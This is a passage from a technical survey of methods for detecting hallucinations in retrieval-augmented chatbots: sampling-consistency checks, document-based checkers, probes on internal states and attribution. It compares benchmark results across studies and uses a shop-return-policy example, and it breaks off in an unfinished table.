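The score is the share of the new answers that match the original. Suppose the chatbot's first search found the old policy page. Ten answers sampled from the same prompt would all depend on that page, and most would be "14 days". A reworded search might find the current page, so some answers would change to "30 days" and the score would fall.

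R2C averaged an AUROC of 0.82 across five such systems and three question sets, more than 5% above the best earlier scores. It needed about three extra answers per question, while the other methods used ten. It also used an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for the others. R2C still depends on what the collection contains. If the shop never uploaded its current policy, every search would return the old page and the chatbot's answers would all agree on "14 days".

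## Consistency checks against samples and against documents

In plain generation, a consistency check can usually compare an answer only with more samples from the same model. RAG adds the retrieved documents, which a detector can use instead.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assume that a model repeats the facts it knows, while the details it invents vary from one sample to the next. Their method has three steps:

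1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Give the model the same prompt again, with enough randomness for the new answers to differ. They drew 20 samples.
3. Compare each sentence with each sample and average the results.

They tried five kinds of comparison, and two worked best. One uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a sentence $r$ and samples $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the score is

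$$S(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradiction}\mid s_n,r).$$

The other method asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If the electronics shop's chatbot answers "14 days" without documents, and 13 of the 20 samples give a different period, the score is about 0.65.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages and labelled their 1,908 sentences, 73% of which were at least partly false. The prompted and entailment versions both had an AUPRC of 0.93 for finding the false sentences. The best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities had an AUPRC of 0.88, and a random ranking would have 0.73.

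### Samples that share a document

Suppose the policy page has the line "Return period: laptops 30 days, opened software 14 days", and the chatbot answers that laptops can be returned within 14 days. The model generates all 20 samples from that same line, so it may make the same mistake each time. If it does, all the samples give 14 days and the SelfCheckGPT score is 0.

The opposite error is also possible. If the page lists a dozen conditions, a sound answer might mention that a refund takes five days, while the samples mention other conditions. The prompted version would then count most samples as not supporting that sentence and flag it, even though the page supports it.

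Niu and colleagues ran the first test on RAGTruth in 2024, drawing three samples per response and using GPT-3.5-turbo for the comparison. SelfCheckGPT's F1 was 0.44 on question answering, 0.75 on data-to-text writing and 0.40 on summarization. Flagging every data-to-text response would score nearly 0.8, so the 0.75 doesn't show that SelfCheckGPT can detect hallucinations in that task. On question answering, SelfCheckGPT caught 58% of the hallucinated answers, and 35% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

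Results in newer tests are mostly no better on RAGTruth, but they vary with the test set. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compares the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with a language model that judges the answer against the document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) generated the three samples for SelfCheckGPT and was also the judge. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Test set | SelfCheckGPT | Judge with the document |
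|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.906 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.586 | 0.825 |
| Dolly | 0.733 | 0.692 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.795 | 0.766 |

The judge gives only yes-or-no decisions, which puts it at a disadvantage on AUROC. SelfCheckGPT also has an advantage, because the samples apparently came from Claude even when another model had written the answer. If a weaker model misreads the policy page and Claude does not, the samples will contradict the error. This makes a useful detector, but it no longer tests whether a model agrees with itself. The low score on RAGTruth may be due to length, since its answers to questions average 119 words, and two sound answers of that length can easily cover different points.

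In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth with three open models. It scored 0.64 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SelfCheckGPT with ten samples per question on a relabelled version of RAGTruth. Every response it flagged was hallucinated, but it caught only 17% of the hallucinated responses. One would expect this if samples usually repeat the response's error, although a threshold below the 0.5 they used would have caught more.

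### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure the spread of samples in the model's internal states instead of in the text. For each of $K$ sampled answers, they take the vector of the last token in a middle layer. They then compute the covariance of every pair of vectors, which gives a $K\times K$ matrix $\Sigma$. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of this matrix, after adding a small constant $\alpha=0.001$ to its diagonal so that no eigenvalue is zero:

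$$E=\frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\lambda_k$$

With two samples whose centred vectors have length 1 and correlation $r$, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are $1+r$ and $1-r$. If the vectors are identical ($r = 1$), EigenScore is (ln 2.001 + ln 0.001)/2, or about −3.1. If they are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), it is about 0. A higher score means the samples differ more in meaning, to the extent that the vectors represent meaning.

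Chen and colleagues tested it with a passage in the prompt (CoQA and SQuAD) and without one (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). An answer counted as wrong if it was not similar enough to the reference. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023:

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Similarity of the samples' wording | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
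| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore worked about as well with a passage as without one, which is good evidence that it carries over to this kind of task. But the task is an easy version of RAG, because the answers are short and Chen and colleagues removed the SQuAD questions that the passage doesn't answer. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes CoQA as an "idealized RAG" scenario with perfect retrieval, and reports that training-free detectors did substantially worse on noisier retrieved text.

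EigenScore also does worse on long answers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an AUROC on RAGTruth of 0.60 for Llama-2-7B and 0.66 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 on Dolly. EigenScore represents each answer as one vector, which a single wrong detail in a hundred words may barely change. The labels differ too, since RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported words instead of comparing the answer with a reference.

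Chen and colleagues recognise that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They suspected that extreme values in its internal states make a model overconfident, so they clipped the largest and smallest 0.2% of values while it generated the samples. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points for any score they tested, so it probably leaves most repeated errors undetected.

### The document as the reference

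Manakul and colleagues had already tried replacing the samples with a document, using the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article as the only reference and keeping the same comparisons. The correlation between passage scores and human ratings of accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the prompted version and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the entailment version. It fell from 0.65 to 0.29 for a third version, which looks for words that are rare in the samples, because a single paragraph has too few words for reliable counts. The same software can therefore check against samples or a document, provided that it compares meaning and not word frequencies.

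This change fixes the problem in the misread policy example. The page still says "laptops 30 days" however many times the chatbot misreads it, so an entailment model that takes the page as its first text should find that the page contradicts "14 days". But the checker has to interpret the line correctly itself, and Niu and colleagues' results, given in the table as F1 by task, show how much detection depends on that.

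| Detector | Reference | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5-turbo | Three samples | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with a prompt | Source text | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | Source text | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

On two of the three tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo detected hallucinations better when it checked responses against samples than against the source. In question answering, when given the source, it flagged so many sound answers that its precision was 0.19, hardly better than random flagging. The trained model, which marks the unsupported words, did much better on every task. Its training examples came from the same collection and generators as the test examples, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

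Smaller checkers need less compute to run on every answer. One is MiniCheck, by Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024). It had weak results on the separate RAGTruth tasks in Rathmayr's experiments, which shows that access to the document does not guarantee a good detector. LettuceDetect, by Kovács and Recski (2025), processes the document, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or not, so an operator can highlight "14 days" instead of flagging the whole reply. Like Niu's model, it was trained on RAGTruth's labels.

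### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, also returns the sentences in the document that justify its verdict. It uses a language model, GPT-4o mini in the main tests, as follows:

1. It splits each sentence of the answer into claims, without access to the document.
2. It divides the document into overlapping windows of 25 sentences and judges each claim against each window as supported, contradicted or absent. A contradiction in any window outweighs support in another, and support outweighs absence.
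3. It judges each claim again against the whole document. The window that supported or contradicted the claim serves only as a hint about where to look.
4. It flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or absent.

One window might contain the 30-day return period for laptops, and another the rule that the customer must have the receipt. No single window then supports the claim that a customer can return a laptop within 30 days if she has the receipt, so step 2 labels the claim absent. Step 3 should correct this label.

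RAGTruth's labels were too incomplete for testing such a detector. An earlier project, RAGTruth++, had relabelled 408 responses and raised the number of passages marked as hallucinations from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabelled the test set more broadly. The original annotators had missed, for example, a summary's mention of "100 passengers and 5 crew" when the article said that 100 people were ill, 95 of them passengers. Of the new marks, 39% were unsupported generalizations and 25% were errors of number or logic. Scores based on the original labels understate a detector's precision because they count some correct flags as false alarms.

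These are the results on the 2,675 relabelled responses:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara's checker, a commercial product | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

RT4CHART's F1 was 0.81 on question answering, 0.74 on summarization and 0.93 on data-to-text writing. Its lead is smaller than it looks, because the new labels mark roughly 60% of the responses as hallucinated, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.75. LettuceDetect was trained on the incomplete labels, which may explain why it misses so many hallucinations. The relabelling may also favour RT4CHART, because a language model selected the responses to review and two of RT4CHART's developers then reviewed them.

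Splitting the answer into claims mainly helps to locate errors. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt reached an F1 of 0.73 at judging whole answers, close to RT4CHART's 0.78. At finding the exact words that were wrong, the single prompt scored 0.08 and RT4CHART 0.40. With GLM-4.7 instead of GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART caught 99% of the hallucinated responses in the larger set, but its precision fell to 0.66. The GPT-4o mini version costs about one cent per response.

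Jia and colleagues check smaller units, namely names, numbers and noun phrases. For each one, their method finds the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text and measures whether the wording matches, whether the meanings are similar according to a text-embedding model, and whether the numbers agree. It then repeats the measurements after small changes, such as removing the best piece of evidence or stripping punctuation, and treats a match as less reliable if it depends on such details. They use these scores to train a language model that marks unsupported names and numbers.

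These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B (2024). RAGAS and RefChecker are two existing document checkers that use language models.

| Detector | RAGTruth | HotpotQA | DelucionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| RefChecker | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| RAGAS | 0.748 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Entity verification | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.857 |

All three document checkers beat SelfCheckGPT on every set, and this held for both Llama-2 models. The policy page shows a weakness in entity verification. Its line about return periods contains both "30 days" and "14 days", so both match the wording exactly and agree equally well with the numbers. These two measurements can't detect that the chatbot attached "14 days" to the wrong product. The trained model might still learn to detect this, since it processes the whole answer as well as the scores.

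### Rewriting the claim

Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, lets a tester check a program without knowing the right output. The tester changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably, then checks whether it does. MetaQA, by Yang and colleagues (2025), applies this to plain generation by rewriting an answer with synonyms and antonyms. For example, it might rewrite "The return period for a laptop is 14 days" as "The return period for a laptop is two weeks" and "The return period for a laptop is not 14 days". If the original is right, a language model should accept the first version and reject the second.

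The model gives these verdicts from memory. If it has firmly learned the old 14-day rule, it will respond exactly as it should for a true claim, and MetaQA will miss the error. Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025) point out in *MetaRAG* that methods like MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT target standalone models, while a RAG answer has to be consistent with the retrieved evidence. MetaRAG instead splits the answer into single facts, rewrites each one separately, and checks the rewritten versions against the documents. With the current policy page as evidence, the "two weeks" version should fail and the "not 14 days" version should pass, the reverse of the pattern for a supported claim.

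Checking against the document doesn't seem to be enough if the detector still rewrites whole answers. Yu and colleagues adapted MetaQA in this way, and the adapted version caught 10% of the hallucinated responses in their larger set and 22% on RAGTruth++. One wrong detail in a long answer may have little effect on the verdict when the whole answer is rewritten. Their comparison did not include MetaRAG, so it is unclear how much splitting the answer helps.

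*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) changes the documents instead of the answer. If the shop edits the page to allow 45 days and asks again, the chatbot should answer "45 days". Editing the stored page before the software splits it into chunks tests both the search and the model, while editing a chunk already in the prompt tests only the model. The check can reveal that a system ignores its documents, but it requires a second run and does not score individual answers.

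### What document checkers miss

Like any support detector, a document checker will pass "14 days" if the search returns the old policy page, and the test labels usually mark that answer as supported too. The TRIVIA+ guidelines required annotators to mark a claim as supported if the article stated it, even if the claim was clearly wrong. Yu and colleagues note the opposite problem with RT4CHART, which can flag true statements when the retrieved text is incomplete.

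All the detectors tested on TRIVIA+, whose longest documents have 94,000 characters, scored lower on long inputs. For documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters, the Claude judge had an F1 of 0.72, SelfCheckGPT with Claude's samples had 0.73, and a Mistral-7B model trained as a detector had 0.70. Above 5,000 characters, the judge's F1 fell to 0.62 and the other two fell to about 0.5. Length may not explain the whole drop, because F1 would also fall if hallucinations were rarer among the long documents.

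Dividing a document into windows helps with long documents but creates other errors. When Yu and colleagues shortened RT4CHART's windows from 25 sentences to 15, precision fell from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.68. A short window can omit the sentence that resolves an apparent contradiction, and using more windows creates more chances to flag a contradiction by mistake. Windows also make it harder to check claims that depend on several passages. Judging each claim again against the whole document raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.66 to 0.72 but left F1 on the larger set unchanged. Such claims are not always a serious obstacle, since entity verification did at least as well on HotpotQA as on RAGTruth for two of the three generators.

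RT4CHART can also miss a change in certainty. If the page says that the shop "may" refund shipping costs and the chatbot's answer states that it will, RT4CHART may mark that answer as supported because the topic and most of the words match.

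## Classifiers on internal states

A document checker judges from the text whether the policy page supports "14 days". When a language model processes the page and the answer together, its internal states may indicate whether they agree, even if the model would misjudge the answer when asked. A probe is trained to extract this information. It needs one pass through the model instead of many samples, but what it learns depends heavily on the labels in its training data.

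### How to build a probe

Building a probe involves four choices:

1. Which layer to use. The first layers mostly represent the words themselves and the last ones mostly serve to predict the next token, so researchers usually try several layers in between.
2. Which token to use. The model computes each token's vector from all the text up to that point, so the vector at the last token can summarize the whole answer. Some probes use the average over the answer's tokens instead.
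3. How to label the answers. People or a stronger model can compare each answer with an answer key or with the retrieved documents.
4. What kind of classifier to train. The simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{hallucinated})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

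For example, if the vector is (1.2, 0.3), the weights are (1.5, −1) and the constant is −0.5, the sum is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, which give a probe a lot of information but also many ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell built SAPLMA in 2023 to detect false statements without reference to any document. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, they took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from a table of chemical elements, then used the number from another row to write the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

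They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B or Llama-2-7B, two open models with 32 layers, and recorded a vector of 4,096 numbers from one of five layers between the middle and the end. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

With OPT-6.7B, the classifier worked best on the 20th layer, where accuracy averaged 71%, compared with 64% on the last layer and about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 81% for cities and companies but only 61–62% for animals and chemical elements. With Llama-2-7B, the average reached 83%. Showing OPT-6.7B a few examples and then asking it whether the statement was true gave only 54%. Training the same classifier on vectors from BERT, an older text model, also gave 54%, which suggests that the wording of the statements was little help in predicting their truth across topics.

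In this test, the model processed the statements but did not write them, and it had no documents to compare them with. SAPLMA therefore tests only half of the argument for carry-over. It tests whether internal states can indicate falsehood, but not whether they also indicate a mismatch with a document.

### HalluRAG

Ridder and Schilling tested this second possibility with HalluRAG, which uses nearly the same kind of classifier. To prevent the models from answering from memory, they collected sentences from Wikipedia articles created after February 22, 2024, and checked that the dates in each sentence's references were also after that day. For each sentence, GPT-4o wrote a question that the sentence answers.

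Each question appeared in two prompts, an answerable one with the passage containing the answer and an unanswerable one with unrelated text from another article. The number of passages, their length and the wording of the instructions varied. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B then answered without being told to make mistakes. About 21% of Llama's sentences and 10% of Mistral's were hallucinated.

GPT-4o labelled each sentence by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it conflicted with the passage. Its labels matched human labels on 97.8% of 274 sentences. Ridder and Schilling repeated examples from the rarer groups until hallucinated and non-hallucinated sentences were equally common, as were the two kinds of prompt, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four kinds of vector they tried.

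| Generator | One classifier for both prompts | Answerable prompts only | Unanswerable prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.4–66.0% | 75.2–78.2% | 82.0–87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.5–74.9% | 68.6–70.7% | 99.6–100% |

A single classifier reached at most 75% accuracy, which Ridder and Schilling consider too low for a safeguard on its own. Accuracy was about 50% for a larger model, Llama-2-13B. Separate classifiers did much better, except for Mistral on answerable prompts. Mistral also rarely hallucinated, so its results depend on few distinct hallucinations.

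### What the separate classifiers suggest

Ridder and Schilling conclude that models encode hallucinations differently in the two kinds of prompt. If they are right, there is no single hallucination signal even within RAG, so one signal is less likely to cover both RAG and plain generation.

Another explanation is that HalluRAG labels "I don't know" as a hallucination on answerable prompts but not on unanswerable ones. A probe that only recognises refusals would be right almost every time on unanswerable prompts, and Ridder and Schilling acknowledge that recognising refusals is most of what the task requires there. On answerable prompts, the same probe would wrongly pass every refusal and flag the sound answer "30 days".

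Another of their results fits this explanation. Classifiers trained only on answerable prompts did no better than guessing on the full test set, half of which came from unanswerable prompts. If they were still about 75% accurate on the answerable half, they must have been only about 25% accurate on the other half. A probe that had learned to treat refusals as hallucinations would make these errors.

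The results therefore don't show whether a model's internal state while inventing a return period differs when the page gives the correct one. A better experiment would remove the refusals, train the classifier on one kind of prompt, and test it on the other.

An operator using separate classifiers has to know which one to apply, and this seems feasible. *SIRIN* reports that a probe could predict from a question and its passage whether the passage contained the answer, with an AUROC of 0.879 on SQuAD 2.0. A text classifier first trained to recognise entailment reached 0.913, so this step doesn't require internal states.

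The classifiers transferred poorly to other RAG data. When Ridder and Schilling trained on HalluRAG and tested on RAGTruth, accuracy was 50–53% for Llama-2-7B and 55–57% for Mistral-7B. When they trained on RAGTruth and tested on HalluRAG, it was 50–55% and 58–64%. They attribute this to the small size and limited variety of their dataset, which had 1,080 prompts for each version of a model. The reversed label for refusals could also contribute. But Dubanowska's probes also fell close to guessing when transferred between RAGTruth and SQuAD, which don't use HalluRAG's labels.

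### Hallucination neurons

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether one signal can detect hallucinations across different subjects. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the internal state in proportion to that number. Gao and colleagues (2025) had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict hallucinations on trivia questions.

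Vaddi and Vaddi measured the contribution of neuron $j$ as its activation times the length of the vector it adds, $a_j\lVert w_j\rVert$, which gives hundreds of thousands of numbers per question. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers, with a penalty that sets the weights of most neurons to zero. They did this separately for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgment and computer code.

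The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the other five. Transfer worked best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Some results were far below chance. For one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated wrong answers as safer than right ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because the domains also differ in their tasks and the experiment counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. In the finance test, the model had to classify a sentence about a company as positive, negative or neutral, and choosing the wrong category is hardly a fabrication. In the morality and code tests, the model had to choose between two answers. If it is biased towards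 "yes" on one test and "no" on the other, a classifier that mostly detects which answer the model gave could have its predictions reversed from one test to the other.

The selection of neurons was also not very stable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with another random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons chosen in at least one run were chosen in both. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant, so the neurons seem to be markers of error rather than its cause.

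None of these tests used retrieved documents, but a probe that fails to transfer from trivia to law in plain generation will probably not transfer to RAG either.

More varied training data may help detectors work on new datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and tested them on the third. The AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. *CHORD* reports a similar test of four existing kinds of trained detector, including SAPLMA, with six datasets for training and a seventh for testing. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.68. The two papers used different datasets and models, so variety may not fully explain the improvement. The best method that needs no training still did better in the *CHORD* test, with an average of 0.72.

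### Whose internal states a probe needs

When the chatbot answers the laptop question without documents, an error comes from a gap or mistake in its memory, and an observer model's states contain no direct information about that gap or mistake. When the prompt includes the current policy page, any model that can understand the page could represent the conflict between "laptops 30 days" and "14 days", regardless of which model wrote the answer.

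In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on observer models from the Gemma-2 family. They took news summaries and had a GPT-4.1 model replace one sentence with either a faithful sentence or one that contained an invented detail. A linear probe on the observer's vector at the final full stop had an F1 of 0.99 on one set of summaries and 0.97 on another. It did nearly as well when trained on one set and tested on the other.

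These scores probably overstate performance in real use because the errors came from a model instructed to write them, which O'Neill and colleagues name as their main limitation. They also built a harder set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one. In one, a bald man goes for a haircut. The F1 was 0.75 with a 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one. Flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of them contained contradictions.

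Their other experiments suggest that the probe partly measures whether text repeats something earlier. When they applied it to a million passages of ordinary text, those with the lowest hallucination scores were full of repeated phrases. They also added the probe's weight vector to the internal states of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model while it was writing summaries. Pushing strongly towards hallucination raised the share of hallucinated summaries to 86%. Pushing the other way gave 35%, but 84% of the summaries were then repetitive. Detecting repetition is useful in RAG, where a sound answer often repeats the retrieved text, but it could also give a correct paraphrase a high hallucination score. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because a baseline that counts shared words had an F1 of only 0.66 on the stories.

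### Grounding Probes and proxy analyzers

Rathmayr and colleagues applied the observer design to errors that models had made unprompted. They wrote in their October 2026 paper that they knew of no earlier work that probed a separate model, although O'Neill and colleagues had done so more than a year before. The main advance is the test data, 2,700 RAGTruth responses with human labels.

The probe averages the observer's vectors from a middle layer over the response's tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. In a comparison on part of the training data, the average vector gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, while a single vector near the end of the response gave 0.63 to 0.70. One wrong detail early in a long response may have little effect on the last few vectors.

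| Observer | All responses, AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.894 |

The scores were lower within single tasks. Across the four observers, they ranged from 0.858 to 0.870 for question answering, from 0.861 to 0.880 for data-to-text writing and from 0.770 to 0.838 for summarization. With the largest observer, AUROC also varied by generator, from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B. The good transfer to HaluEval's question-answering task is encouraging, but a model wrote the errors in that task on instruction.

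The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 was 0.763 on all responses but about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Only about 10% of those two models' responses contain hallucinations, which tends to lower F1. An operator using a strong generator would have to choose a new threshold.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* reports similar results with seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It trains a combination of four classifiers on 18 kinds of feature instead of using the vectors directly. These features include how much attention each part of the network gives to the source and the length of the state vectors. The best AUROC for each observer was between 0.814 and 0.837 on RAGTruth, and the smallest observer came within about 0.01 of the largest.

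This result is weaker evidence about internal states than Rathmayr's. One of the features is the score of a separate document checker, and two others measure the answer's length and its word overlap with the source. The test responses also seem to come from a random split, so the training data can include other responses to the same documents. The claim that the method works equally well for every generator is unsupported, because the processed data did not record which model wrote each response and the analysis used artificial groups.

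On LLM-AggreFact, which the paper did not use for training, the AUROC fell to 0.733–0.768. Balanced accuracy was 67–70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck. The paper attributes the gap to length, since it cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Six to nine of the features reversed direction on the new data. For instance, a long document shares a smaller fraction of its words with any answer, whether or not the answer is sound. A retailer's policy pages can easily exceed 1,200 characters, so a detector with this weakness would need training on documents of realistic length.

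### Moving the probe or changing the text

*CHORD*'s results seem to contradict all this. In its main test, it trained existing detectors on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third. SAPLMA's average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 for each of the eight target models, and three other trained detectors did no better. These results agree with the paper's pilot study on models of the same size.

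These tests changed the model that supplied the internal states. Logistic regression assigns a weight to each position in a vector, but a position has no fixed meaning across models. The 100th number may tend to be high for false answers in one model and represent something unrelated in another. *CHORD* checked how similar the models' states were by finding the ten nearest neighbours of each example in each model. Only 3–11% of the neighbours were the same in both models, though this was above the 0.2% expected by chance.

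Grounding Probes changes who wrote the text but keeps the same observer, the model whose internal states the probe reads, so the probe's weights still apply. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on another observer's states, but they expect it to fail. Even changing the numerical precision of the same observer lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
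| The model that supplies the states, with the same trained probe | *CHORD*'s tests of existing detectors | Near guessing |
| The author of the text, with the same observer and probe | Grounding Probes, leaving out one generator | AUROC falls by at most about 0.02 |
| The observer, with a new probe for each | Grounding Probes, proxy analyzers | Similar AUROC for every observer |

A probe is specific to the model whose internal states it was trained on, but that model need not be the generator, so there is no contradiction.

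A trained detector can work on models it wasn't trained on if it doesn't depend on fixed positions. *CHORD*'s own detector splits a model's internal states into blocks and learns from the similarities and distances between blocks across layers and tokens. Training repeatedly holds out one model and favours changes that also improve detection on that model. The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.80 on unseen model families. Most of its seven test sets have no documents, so it is unclear whether it would find claims that retrieved documents don't support.

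Most of *CHORD*'s data comes from plain generation. Mrykhin and Malykh tested whether observers need documents to compare by using TriviaQA without passages. Their probe adds a few learned vectors to the start of the input, which adapt the frozen model's states to the task, and then applies a linear classifier. They trained each detector on its own model's answers and tested it on other models' answers, using Gemma3-12B and three sizes of Qwen3.

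Observers worked here too, even across model families. Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was based on, which suggests that the generator's own states have some advantage. But the best detector for a given generator was usually the one based on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, possibly because a large model encodes facts that a smaller one gets wrong.

Another reason may be that models find the same questions difficult. In most of Mrykhin and Malykh's tests, their probe predicted errors better before the model answered than a plain linear probe did afterwards. A detector that recognises obscure questions could work on any generator without judging the answer, as Seo and colleagues found with question-only classifiers.

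Observer size seems to matter less in RAG than in plain generation. Without documents, the largest observer was usually the best, but on RAGTruth, moving from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised AUROC by only 0.015. This is some evidence that detection may depend on the observer's stored knowledge in plain generation, but only on comparing the response with the retrieved documents in RAG. The studies used different data and probes, so a direct comparison would be more convincing.

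### Training a probe or asking the model

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each of their four observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They used a single untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

In *SIRIN*, a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned to judge responses outperformed the probes. Its AUROC was 0.918 to 0.935 on the separate RAGTruth tasks, which was 0.055 to 0.090 above the best probe on each. On answers to SQuAD 2.0 questions, it scored 0.870 and the best probe 0.784. GPT-5.4-mini, with no training for the task, scored 0.820 to 0.888 on the RAGTruth tasks and 0.846 on SQuAD 2.0.

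If an operator has enough labels to train a good probe, fine-tuning a judge on them could therefore give better results. Prompting a recent model could do about as well as a probe and needs no labels. The probe's main advantage is that it takes little computation to train once the states are available, and Rathmayr's smallest observer takes only about 60 milliseconds per response. Combining methods also helps. Averaging the scores of the largest Grounding Probe and LettuceDetect, the checker that labels individual words, gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 and 0.864 separately.

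### Observer probes trained without documents

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on answers to questions asked without documents, labelled by their word overlap with an answer key, and tested the probes on RAGTruth. This is close to the most important test, which is transfer from plain generation to RAG without retraining. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.723 across the four observers, although most of them had 428,619 training examples. Comparable probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses scored between 0.786 and 0.851.

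The missing documents account for only part of the loss. The two sets of probes also used different layers and numerical precision, and the labels changed from correctness to support. A score of about 0.7 is not strong evidence that the probes kept a real signal, because response length alone does nearly as well on the same responses, and a probe can raise its score on the pooled test by recognising the task. Scores for each task would show whether the probes kept any signal beyond these shortcuts, but Rathmayr and colleagues do not report them for these probes.

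## Attribution and attention to the retrieved documents

A probe may indicate that "14 days" is probably wrong, but it doesn't show where the model got the figure. In RAG, attribution can show whether the figure came from the policy page, and several detectors flag an answer as a likely hallucination if the model made little use of the documents. In plain generation, the prompt contains only the question, so attribution can only trace the answer to a few words such as "return" and "laptop".

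### Attribution over a question

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested whether attribution can reveal false answers in plain generation. They expected attributions to concentrate on a few important words when the model has learned the answer, such as "Germany" in a question about the capital of Germany, and to spread over the whole question when it has not. In one example consistent with this, Falcon-40B correctly named the Mediterranean island where the resort town of Sliema lies, and its attributions were concentrated on "town" and "island".

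They used integrated gradients, which changes the input from zeros to the real question in small steps and adds up each token's effect on the output probability. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these attributions whether the answer was false. For comparison, they trained classifiers on three other kinds of data from the same models. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters and four question sets: TriviaQA, capitals, founders and places of birth.

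| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.34–0.68 |
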